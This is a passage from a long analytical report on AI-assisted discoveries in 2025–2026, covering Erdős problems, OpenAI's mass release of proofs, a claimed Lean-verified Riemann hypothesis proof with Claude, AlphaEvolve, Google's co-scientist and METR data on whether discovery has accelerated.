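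The difference mattered even before the announcement. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that people had solved some of them years earlier.

Finding a forgotten solution can be hard, especially if its author used different terms from Erdős. It is useful because it saves other people from working on a solved problem, but it is not innovation. Swanson joined two halves of an argument that no article had put together, while each of the papers GPT-5 located already contained an answer. The word "found" may cause some of the confusion, since people can find a solution by working it out or by looking it up.

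### The first new solutions

*AI for mathematics* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that AI tools had helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems by late March 2026, some with almost no human involvement. The first result to attract much attention came on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit-distance conjecture.

The conjecture concerns the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Erdős thought that this number grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any ε above 0 once n is large enough. Disproving this requires ever larger sets of points that reach or exceed this bound for one fixed ε.

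Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques solved other important problems, and within weeks people had substantially improved the result. This follow-up work is good evidence that the proof mattered to mathematicians.

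A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Google DeepMind reported that its system AlphaProof Nexus had settled nine more Erdős problems. Many were in additive combinatorics, the study of what happens when one adds sets of numbers. The system also wrote its proofs in Lean.

On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of its model Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as "a selection" of results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Three concerned Erdős problems. The model found the arguments, people used the model to write them up as papers, and the model then formalised the results in Lean.

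The reported cost was low, but readers interpreted it differently. OpenAI said the tokens needed for "these problems" cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took the figure to mean less than $2,000 for each problem. More importantly, he noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

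A comment on Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. At 5%, ten successes would imply 200 attempts. The comment also said that OpenAI had tried and failed to solve the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. But in September, OpenAI announced that a model had helped it solve one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem (Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). A claimed solution to another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

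### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased internal model. OpenAI also gave the number of problems the model had tried, which was about 4,000 according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

The results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) include a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colours. They also include a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n³ for the method taught in schools.

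OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and says it solved special cases of another 27%. The success rate therefore depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts | Number of problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution, by OpenAI's count | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean certificate | About 156 | 3.9% |

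The model succeeded 372 times in 4,000 attempts, so it neither solves most of the problems it tries nor almost always fails and relies on a vast number of attempts. The number of successes alone would not show this. Someone who gave the model a similar set of problems could expect a full solution to about one in 17.

The rate can also be used to estimate the cost of a discovery, including failed attempts. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average computing cost of a result at $100 to $1,000. If a failed attempt cost the same, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000.

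These figures are weak evidence about open problems in general, because the rate depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000. According to Leech and colleagues, an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The rate was 3% on the Erdős problems that Bloom picked for Epoch AI, partly because they were hard. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from one agent with one prompt. If OpenAI also used one agent and one prompt for each unsolved problem, more attempts would probably have solved more problems.

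### Errors and certificates

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that all three contained the same sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Specialists could not have read 722 papers in four days, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many errors the release contained.

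One error can affect several results because the papers build on one another. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This proof relies on two other new papers in the release. If each of the three had an independent 95% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of being correct.

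A Lean certificate removes most of this risk, and 42% of the results came with a complete one. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), reports that about six in ten had a Lean formalisation, but it may have included results for which OpenAI had formalised only part of the argument. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Even a complete certificate covers only the formal statement. If the person or model who translated the problem into Lean left out a condition, the certificate may prove a different and much easier theorem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed as of 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems.

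Outsiders also have little information about how the model reached its results. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

### How many well-known problems have fallen

The number of solved problems means little if the problems are obscure. Leech and colleagues report that the October release included apparent proofs of 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. The ranking comes from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which used language models to compare the importance of problems in pairs. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the most weight, so OpenAI's models influenced how important its own results appeared.

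djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, instead ranked problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, either by AI or during the wave of work that AI set off. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in one year, so the recent pace is 16 times as high.

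Counting mentions favours old conjectures with well-known names, and those that other papers use as an assumption, over questions that matter a great deal to a small field. But mathematicians wrote most of these papers without intending to test AI, and no company could raise its score by choosing easy problems. In August, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at older lists, including Hilbert's problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems, and concluded that mathematics had probably sped up but that this was hard to measure. djbinder's later count makes the acceleration difficult to doubt.

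The count is not a success rate, however, because it covers a fixed number of problems and doesn't include a record of the attempts. AI systems may have tried some of the 68 unresolved problems thousands of times and never been given others.

djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The idea is plausible, because a counterexample is often a single object that a program can generate and check, such as an arrangement of points. Proving that a statement holds in every case usually takes a long argument. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release has almost the same share, 78 of 372 (21%), though the two sets overlap.

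These shares do not directly show whether AI finds it easier to prove conjectures or to refute them. If only a few of the conjectures it tried were false, it could have refuted all of them and still have produced mostly proofs. But people work on largely the same conjectures, and compared with them, AI does not seem to depend more on counterexamples.

### What people knew about the Riemann hypothesis

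The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, one can write it as a sum over all whole numbers or as a product over all primes p:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … = ∏ 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ)

The product links the function to the primes. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and studied its zeros, the values of s where ζ(s) = 0. Mathematicians call the zeros at −2, −4 and so on trivial because they are easy to find. All the others have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859, Riemann conjectured that their real part is always 1/2, which would put them all on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes below x stays about as close to its predicted value as possible.

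Generations of specialists had searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, February 2026) surveyed 165 years of approaches from analysis, geometry and physics, and added one of Connes's own that used only the mathematics of Riemann's time. A forgotten paper was very unlikely to contain a proof, though one could settle a minor Erdős question.

In August, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Claude instead raised the minimum share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution, and Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques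 to lead to one. A single zero off the line would refute the hypothesis, and a bound on the overall share cannot rule out such a zero.

A 199-page paper in OpenAI's October release proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no nontrivial zero has a real part below 1/8, so the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the critical strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region at each edge, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. The count of primes below x therefore differs from its predicted value by at most about x^(7/8), compared with about x^(1/2) under the Riemann hypothesis. For x = 10¹⁶, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, these bounds are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. The 7/8 result has a Lean proof with a nine-line statement, which leaves little room for a mistake in translating the theorem into Lean.

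### The new step

Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November in a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders after division by a prime p, and the task is to count the solutions of an equation in that system.

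In simplified form, the method works like this:

1. Suppose the equation has N solutions, and construct a polynomial that is zero at every one of them.
2. Make it vanish m times at each solution, in the sense that x³ vanishes three times at 0.
3. A polynomial of degree D that is not zero everywhere has at most D zeros, counting repeats. So N × m ≤ D, and N ≤ D/m.

If m is large and D is not much bigger than m × p, then N cannot be much bigger than p. The hard part is constructing a polynomial of such low degree that vanishes so often.

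This does not carry over directly to ordinary primes, because the integers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing many times at a point. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts between unitary groups. Unitary groups are collections of symmetries that preserve lengths in a complex space, and a theta lift turns a highly symmetric function on one group into a highly symmetric function on another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes, so a sum 100 times as long needs a chain about ten times as long.

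The rest of the argument draws on many areas of number theory. Both Stepanov's method and theta lifts were decades old, so the step looks like Boden's first kind of creativity, the combination of familiar ideas.

### Who did what

The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude drafted a version in ordinary prose. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day, and he decided not to publish it.

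Alpöge cannot yet explain the proof from end to end, so it is hard to see how he could have supplied all the mathematics in it. Claude must therefore have done a large part of the work, whoever deserves credit for the central idea. It is less clear how much Alpöge steered Claude. He is an expert in number theory and works for the company that sells Claude, and his own note is the main evidence of how they divided the work.

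The August paper is more explicit, listing Claude (2026) as the sole author and attributing the argument and its verification to the model. Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation", while Alpöge and Ralph Furman studied the result and put it in context. Anthropic adds that Claude worked with another employee, Eric Easley, on the Lean version.

### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code without a conventional paper. The archive has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with no comments to guide a reader. The day after the release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct, on the basis of four checks:

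1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's community library, and experts had examined it there.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The theorem at the end is the one in Mathlib. Two separate tools compared them and found an exact match.
4. The proof follows Lean's logical rules. Several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it.

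The first and third checks address the weakness in OpenAI's October certificates. Alpöge could not have proved an easier theorem by mistake, because the statement existed before the proof. The fourth check addresses possible bugs in Lean. Two of the checkers come with a proof, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false result.

Volunteers also combined the theorem with an earlier formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, a simpler-looking statement equivalent to the hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × ln ln n, where γ is about 0.577.

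Mathematicians can use the theorem right away, since thousands of published results assume it, but they can't yet use the method in the same way. According to Maier, the 250,000 pages surprised Bloom more than the announcement did, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously.

### Solving problems and choosing them

Liu and Shi's near-zero result does not hold for the AI systems of 2026. Their formal definition of innovation requires knowledge that was in neither the system nor the shared stock of human knowledge, and the truth of the Riemann hypothesis was in neither. If a proof belonged to a machine's control function because it only rearranges axioms the machine already had, every theorem a person has ever proved would fail the test too, and there would be no gap in mathematics between people and machines.

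A low success rate also differs from no success at all. Epoch AI describes the successes up to July 2026 as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research. The October figures also show that success had become fairly frequent on a large set of problems, although the model still failed on about nine in ten.

Nearly all of these successes started from questions people had asked. A stated conjecture gives the solver a target, and its fame suggests that an answer would be worth having. Terence Tao (2026) argues that good open problems are becoming scarce because AI is solving them faster than people can replace them. Anyone can pose new problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but mathematicians would learn nothing from solving most of them.

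Claude's work in August is a partial exception. Claude was asked to prove one result but proved another. It then offered to write up the proof as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. That takes some judgement about which results are worth keeping. But Claude did not have to invent the question, because people had been improving the bound on the share of zeros for decades.

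There is less evidence that AI systems can build theories. Some of the proofs contain new methods as well as answers. OpenAI's 7/8 paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing the multiples of various primes, and other researchers have already built on the result. A theory goes further by supplying concepts that let people ask questions they could not have asked before, as non-Euclidean geometry did. The chain of theta lifts might be the start of a theory, but someone first has to extract it from 17 million lines of code in a form people can use.

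## Evidence from computing and the natural sciences

Outside mathematics, AI discoveries are easiest to confirm in computing, because people can test a new program or a new attack on a cipher by running it. In biology and physics, tests take longer, and it can be hard to tell how much the AI added to what people already knew.

### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by making changes and keeping the ones that help. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

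1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function that gives each version one or more numbers.
2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies most of the suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer but better ones.
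4. AlphaEvolve runs the edited program and scores it, starting with easy tests so that it can drop bad versions cheaply.
5. Promising versions go into the database, and the process repeats.

The database also keeps some programs that differ from the current best ones. If AlphaEvolve varied only the best program, it could get stuck on a design that small changes can't improve.

FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system of the same kind, used small language models and needed millions of suggestions, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. The difference is consistent with stronger models being right more often.

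### A multiplication method with 48 steps

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square grids of numbers). The standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2-by-2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4-by-4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

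Some methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they had restrictions. One took 47 but worked only in a number system with two elements. Others did not work on larger matrices, which programs multiply by treating blocks of numbers as single numbers. Novikov and colleagues say that finding a method without these restrictions had been an open problem for 56 years.

AlphaEvolve reached the 48-step method indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. It started from a standard optimisation algorithm. Each version's score depended on the lowest number of multiplications it found and how often it reached that number from random starting points. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise to help the program explore, and a penalty that pushed the values towards whole and half numbers. The program's output is exact, so anyone can check it with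 algebra.

Saving one multiplication in 49 is only about 2%, but the savings compound on larger matrices. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has six levels of 4-by-4 blocks, so it needs (48/49)⁶ as many multiplications as with Strassen's method, or about 12% fewer.

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Ernest Davis (2025), a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that the 48-step method matters much, though he stresses that he is not an expert on the problem. He points out that the method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the 48 steps could require anywhere from 50 to 144 real multiplications, compared with Strassen's 49. Mathematicians also already had methods that are much faster in theory for very large matrices, though too impractical to use.

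The result is therefore correct and new, but of uncertain importance. The value of AlphaEvolve's engineering work is clearer. According to Davis, it improved Google's use of data-centre resources by 0.7% and cut training time for its Gemini models by 1%. These small gains are worthwhile because Google runs these programs constantly.

### AlphaEvolve since 2025

Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve on many more problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports new mathematical constructions and cites work that used the system to show that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to programs that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Google Cloud also offers AlphaEvolve to businesses.

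*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version of the approach that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Matching a published result is easier than finding it first, but the comparison shows that outsiders can reproduce much of what AlphaEvolve does without Google's own software.

Accounts differ on how much expert help AlphaEvolve needs. Google DeepMind has said that the system can work on large classes of problems with little expert supervision for each new one. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Both accounts may be accurate, since a scoring function that takes months to get right for one problem may then work for hundreds of similar ones.

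AlphaEvolve needs automatic scoring, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments, which rules out much of biology and chemistry.

### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

Google's *We're launching a new AI system for scientists* (2025) describes AI co-scientist, a tool that takes a research goal and proposes hypotheses that scientists can test. The tool uses several language models, some to generate ideas and others to assess or rank them.

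Its best-known test concerned how genes move between species of bacteria. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It has a shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which species the phage can infect. José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London study stretches of bacterial DNA that spread by exploiting phages. One family, the cf-PICIs, makes its own capsids but has to take its tails from phages. The group had found the same cf-PICI in seven species of bacteria and wanted to know how it had spread so widely.

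The main events were:

- **January 2023:** The group published a paper showing that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take only the tails.
- **By early 2025:** The group had an answer from its own experiments but had not published it. Google asked the researchers to test the co-scientist, and they gave it the same question.
- **19 February 2025:** Google launched the co-scientist.
- **Later in 2025:** The journal *Cell* published the group's experiments and a separate paper on the AI test.
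- **May 2026:** Google DeepMind published its latest research on the system in *Nature* and opened a version to individual researchers.

The co-scientist proposed that cf-PICIs spread by using tails from different phages, the same answer the group had reached. Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* reports that the system took days to reach a hypothesis that had taken the researchers years to establish.

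According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received only the research question, the introduction to the researchers' paper and its reference list. The researchers were withholding the results because of a pending patent, so the system could not have found them in print.

### How much the earlier paper gave away

The main objection is that the 2023 paper already contained much of the answer. In its title, Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues (2023), in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails*, state the central fact. A commentary in the same issue, Schmidt, Faith and Secor (2023), in *PICI thieves*, also describes how these elements steal tails. The rest of the argument is short:

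1. A cf-PICI needs a tail from a phage.
2. The tail largely determines which species a particle can infect.
3. Almost identical cf-PICIs occur in several species.
4. They may therefore be using tails from phages that infect different species.

The first two facts were public, and the third was part of the question. The hypothesis is a good example of what Swanson called undiscovered public knowledge. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information this way.

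The co-scientist also had much less to filter than Swanson did, because specialists had already chosen the references it received. Those references very probably included the 2023 paper, since the published paper builds on it.

The comparison between days and years is misleading. The researchers spent much of their time on experiments, which the co-scientist did not do. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, the group says it had been thinking about the topic for more than ten years. But that topic must be broader than this question, because the group did not describe the cf-PICI family until 2023.

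The experiments also went beyond the short argument by showing that cf-PICIs can acquire tails outside the cell, which does not follow from the fact that they take tails from phages. In *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) used a short-tailed phage to activate a cf-PICI in the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. The phage's tails apparently did not fit, and the bacteria released capsids that were full of DNA but had no tails and could not infect anything. When the researchers mixed these capsids with loose tails from phages of another species, *E. coli*, the parts joined and could carry the DNA into other bacteria.

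### The four questions applied to the gene-transfer case

The hypothesis was correct. The experiments that support it are also independent of the co-scientist, since the group did them without its help.

No earlier paper seems to have stated the full hypothesis, but the researchers already had it, so it was new to the system but not to the world. The test resembles First Proof in this respect. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) say in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that they chose this design because a new hypothesis from an AI system can take decades to validate.

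The mechanism matters because these elements can carry genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or more harmful. But biologists would have learned about it from the group's own paper even without the AI test.

The researchers chose the question, wrote the introduction, selected the references and did the experiments. They also knew that the question had an answer. The machine combined the facts and ranked the result highly enough for people to notice it. That is a useful part of research and more than recall, but it is a small share of this discovery.

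### Leukaemia drugs, a signature scheme and quantum gravity

The co-scientist has also produced hypotheses that its users did not already hold. In one task, researchers asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and for concentrations to test on cancer cells. Some of its suggestions, such as binimetinib, already had supporting preclinical evidence. Google's researchers classed others, such as KIRA6, as completely novel for this disease. People ran the laboratory tests, and some candidates inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells.

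Where a drug already had supporting evidence, the machine had mainly searched well. A novel candidate that works is closer to a discovery, but the evidence so far comes only from cells, and many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish never help a patient.

Two attacks on cryptographic methods in July 2026 were easier to test. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found them with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One attack significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the reduced version has fewer of them. Cryptographers have long attacked such versions to see how much safety margin the full version has. Neither result affects systems in use.

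*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the two attacks need different checks. The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can test whether it recovers the secret keys and forges signatures. The AES result is a faster method of attack, which is harder to confirm by running it. A Lean proof could help, provided its formal statement describes the attack correctly.

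The theoretical physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper on quantum gravity on 25 November 2026. Physicists have long looked for a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, but the usual calculations give infinite answers. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Chandrasekaran worked extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, and that OpenAI supplied the computing power.

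The paper proposes a theory of gravity in empty space that is meant to give finite answers. The theory also recovers Einstein's equations at low energies and the known formula for the entropy of a black hole. These checks are necessary, since any correct theory has to agree with Einstein's where his works, but they do not confirm the proposal, because they only reproduce known results. The theory has not passed an experimental test, and specialists disagree about it. According to IO+, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and another critic, Peter Woit, called the paper a "publicity stunt".

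On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot yet assess how original the findings are or how much the models contributed.

### Whether discovery has sped up

If AI were making many discoveries, the total number might be rising faster than before. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, looked for such changes. It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of security flaws, probably some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in algorithm optimisation.

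The figures for security flaws cover curl, a tool for transferring data, OpenSSL, an encryption library, the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The last column shows how the pace in 2026 compares with 2025 if the same rate continues all year:

| Software | 2025 | 2026 to date | Marked as AI finds in 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 | 8.3 times |
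| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 | 10.9 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 | 2.5 times |

Discovering a previously unknown security flaw produces new knowledge that is often easy to check, because an attack that exploits the flaw either works or fails. Flaws marked as involving AI account for most of the increase in discoveries in curl and OpenSSL, but very little of the increase at Microsoft. People there may have used AI without recording it, or may have searched harder because they feared that attackers would use AI.

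The extra flaws are less serious on average. Of the 15 AI-marked flaws in curl, 12 had a low severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. By one count, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of reported flaws rose 45%. But attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so growth in exploited flaws could still catch up.

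METR examined seven long-running optimisation records, such as the time needed to train a small language model and the playing strength of the chess program Stockfish. AI had contributed to two of the records, but neither showed a clear change in its rate of improvement. Stockfish had only one change credited to a language model, which made it 0.6% faster. METR found this puzzling, given how many AI-driven optimisations companies and researchers had announced.

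One of the seven records, the exponent in the best theoretical method for multiplying large matrices, has since fallen sharply. METR noted that the six improvements since 2010 had together lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October, OpenAI released mathematical results that lowered it to about 2.25, a drop roughly 50 times as large as those six combined. METR's finding of no acceleration was therefore out of date for this record within two months.

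METR suggests four reasons why some fields have accelerated more than others. People may be spending more on AI in those fields, the problems may suit language models better, the data may be better, or researchers in other fields may be keeping results secret. Secrecy is especially likely for methods that make AI systems cheaper to train, because such methods give a company an advantage over its rivals.

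The data also have weaknesses. AI agents collected and analysed them, and METR expects that some mistakes remain. More importantly for the natural sciences, none of the records comes from biology, chemistry or physics. Experts in those fields mostly judge discoveries by their quality, and METR points out that fields with a simple number to track tend to be ones where checking takes few resources. The note therefore can't show whether AI has sped up laboratory discovery.

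### More papers on fewer topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is a much larger study of the natural sciences, but it counts papers instead of discoveries. It covers 41.3 million papers, which, according to Physics World, date from 1980 to 2025 and come from biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics.

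The researchers used a language model to identify papers that had used AI. Its labels were good but imperfect, scoring 0.875 out of 1 against experts' labels on F1, a measure that falls when the model flags papers that didn't use AI or misses papers that did.

The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.85 times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63% and reduces their engagement with one another by 22%.

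The individual figures do not show that AI tripled anyone's output. Ambitious scientists with well-funded laboratories may be more likely to adopt new tools, and they would probably have published more anyway. The period also includes decades of older machine-learning methods, so the results are a poor guide to what the language models of 2026 do. Counting papers also gives a major discovery the same weight as a finding of no lasting value.

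The narrowing of topics is small, but it matters for discovery. One plausible cause is that AI works best where plenty of data already exist, which draws researchers towards the same established questions. In experiments on creative tasks, AI similarly helped individuals but made their work more alike.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studies the effects of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. AlphaFold encouraged researchers to work on neglected proteins by providing information where there had been little. Early drug development showed no similar shift. Scientists also continued to determine structures by experiment at nearly the same rate, so the predictions seem to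 have supplemented laboratory work without replacing it.

### Successes without a count of failures

A report of one success shows that a system can make a discovery, but not how often it does. Suppose 20 laboratories each give an AI system an unpublished question, and the system has a 5% chance of answering each one correctly. There is a 64% chance that at least one laboratory will get a correct answer. If laboratories report only successes, readers may think the system is far more reliable than it is.

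The gene-transfer test has this problem because it involved a single question. Estimating a success rate would require results from a larger set of unpublished questions. Liakata called the study "more of a showcase paper".

AlphaEvolve's record is better. Novikov and colleagues applied it to more than 50 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. But Davis complained that Google DeepMind had described only the problems where AlphaEvolve beat the best known result, and had not said how many attempts, how much human effort or how much computing each one took. Someone planning to use the system needs those figures to estimate what a success is likely to require.

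The choice of which results to report can greatly change how capable a system seems. One manuscript written by The AI Scientist, a system that runs whole research projects, scored above the average acceptance threshold for human papers at a machine learning workshop. But according to IO+, an independent evaluation of the same system found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors.

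Counting failures takes a lot of work in the natural sciences, because someone has to test the unpromising hypotheses as well as the promising ones. In the follow-up study by Si and colleagues, ideas about prompting took about 100 hours each to try out, even though the projects needed only computers. A similar study in biology would also need cells or animals, and a single hypothesis could take months to test.

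## What experts say about originality

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, but only someone who knows the field can recognise where the ideas in the proof came from. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts, collects short responses to OpenAI's results on 372 open problems. The blog's hosts began collecting them two days after OpenAI released the results in October 2026, because they wanted to record the community's "gut feeling". The contributors chose to write in, so the collection doesn't show how common any view is. Few of them had had time to study a proof closely.

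### Reactions to the October release

Roman Sauer recognised his own method in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, two problems that he thought could not be further apart. The method replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat close up, with a layered object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun on curvature, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. Both papers appeared in the solutions, which Sauer called "deeply creative".

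Sauer is better placed than most people to know where his method had been used before. The model seems to have been the first to apply this existing method to these two problems. In Boden's terms, it combined familiar ideas. Sauer might be inclined to admire a proof that relies on his work, though he said he was stunned rather than pleased.

Dana Moshkovitz's description of OpenAI's proof sounds less like a combination of existing ideas. She had long worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), a blog post by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her first comments on the proof. She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from two codes already familiar in her field. But she had seen the paper for less than a day, found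 it nearly impossible to read without AI help, and found its citations confusing, so she could easily have missed a similar construction in another field.

Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, had been less impressed in August. In a comment under his post *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), he agreed that AI could generate a huge number of results good enough for "a reasonable journal", though not necessarily for a good or great one. In October, he wrote a digest of the new release. Leech and colleagues quote him calling the theorem about the zeros of the zeta function "a very strong intermediate result". He added that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

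Other mathematicians were just as surprised by the October results. Tim Santens had considered the zeta function theorem "complete science fiction". In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one of the October proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

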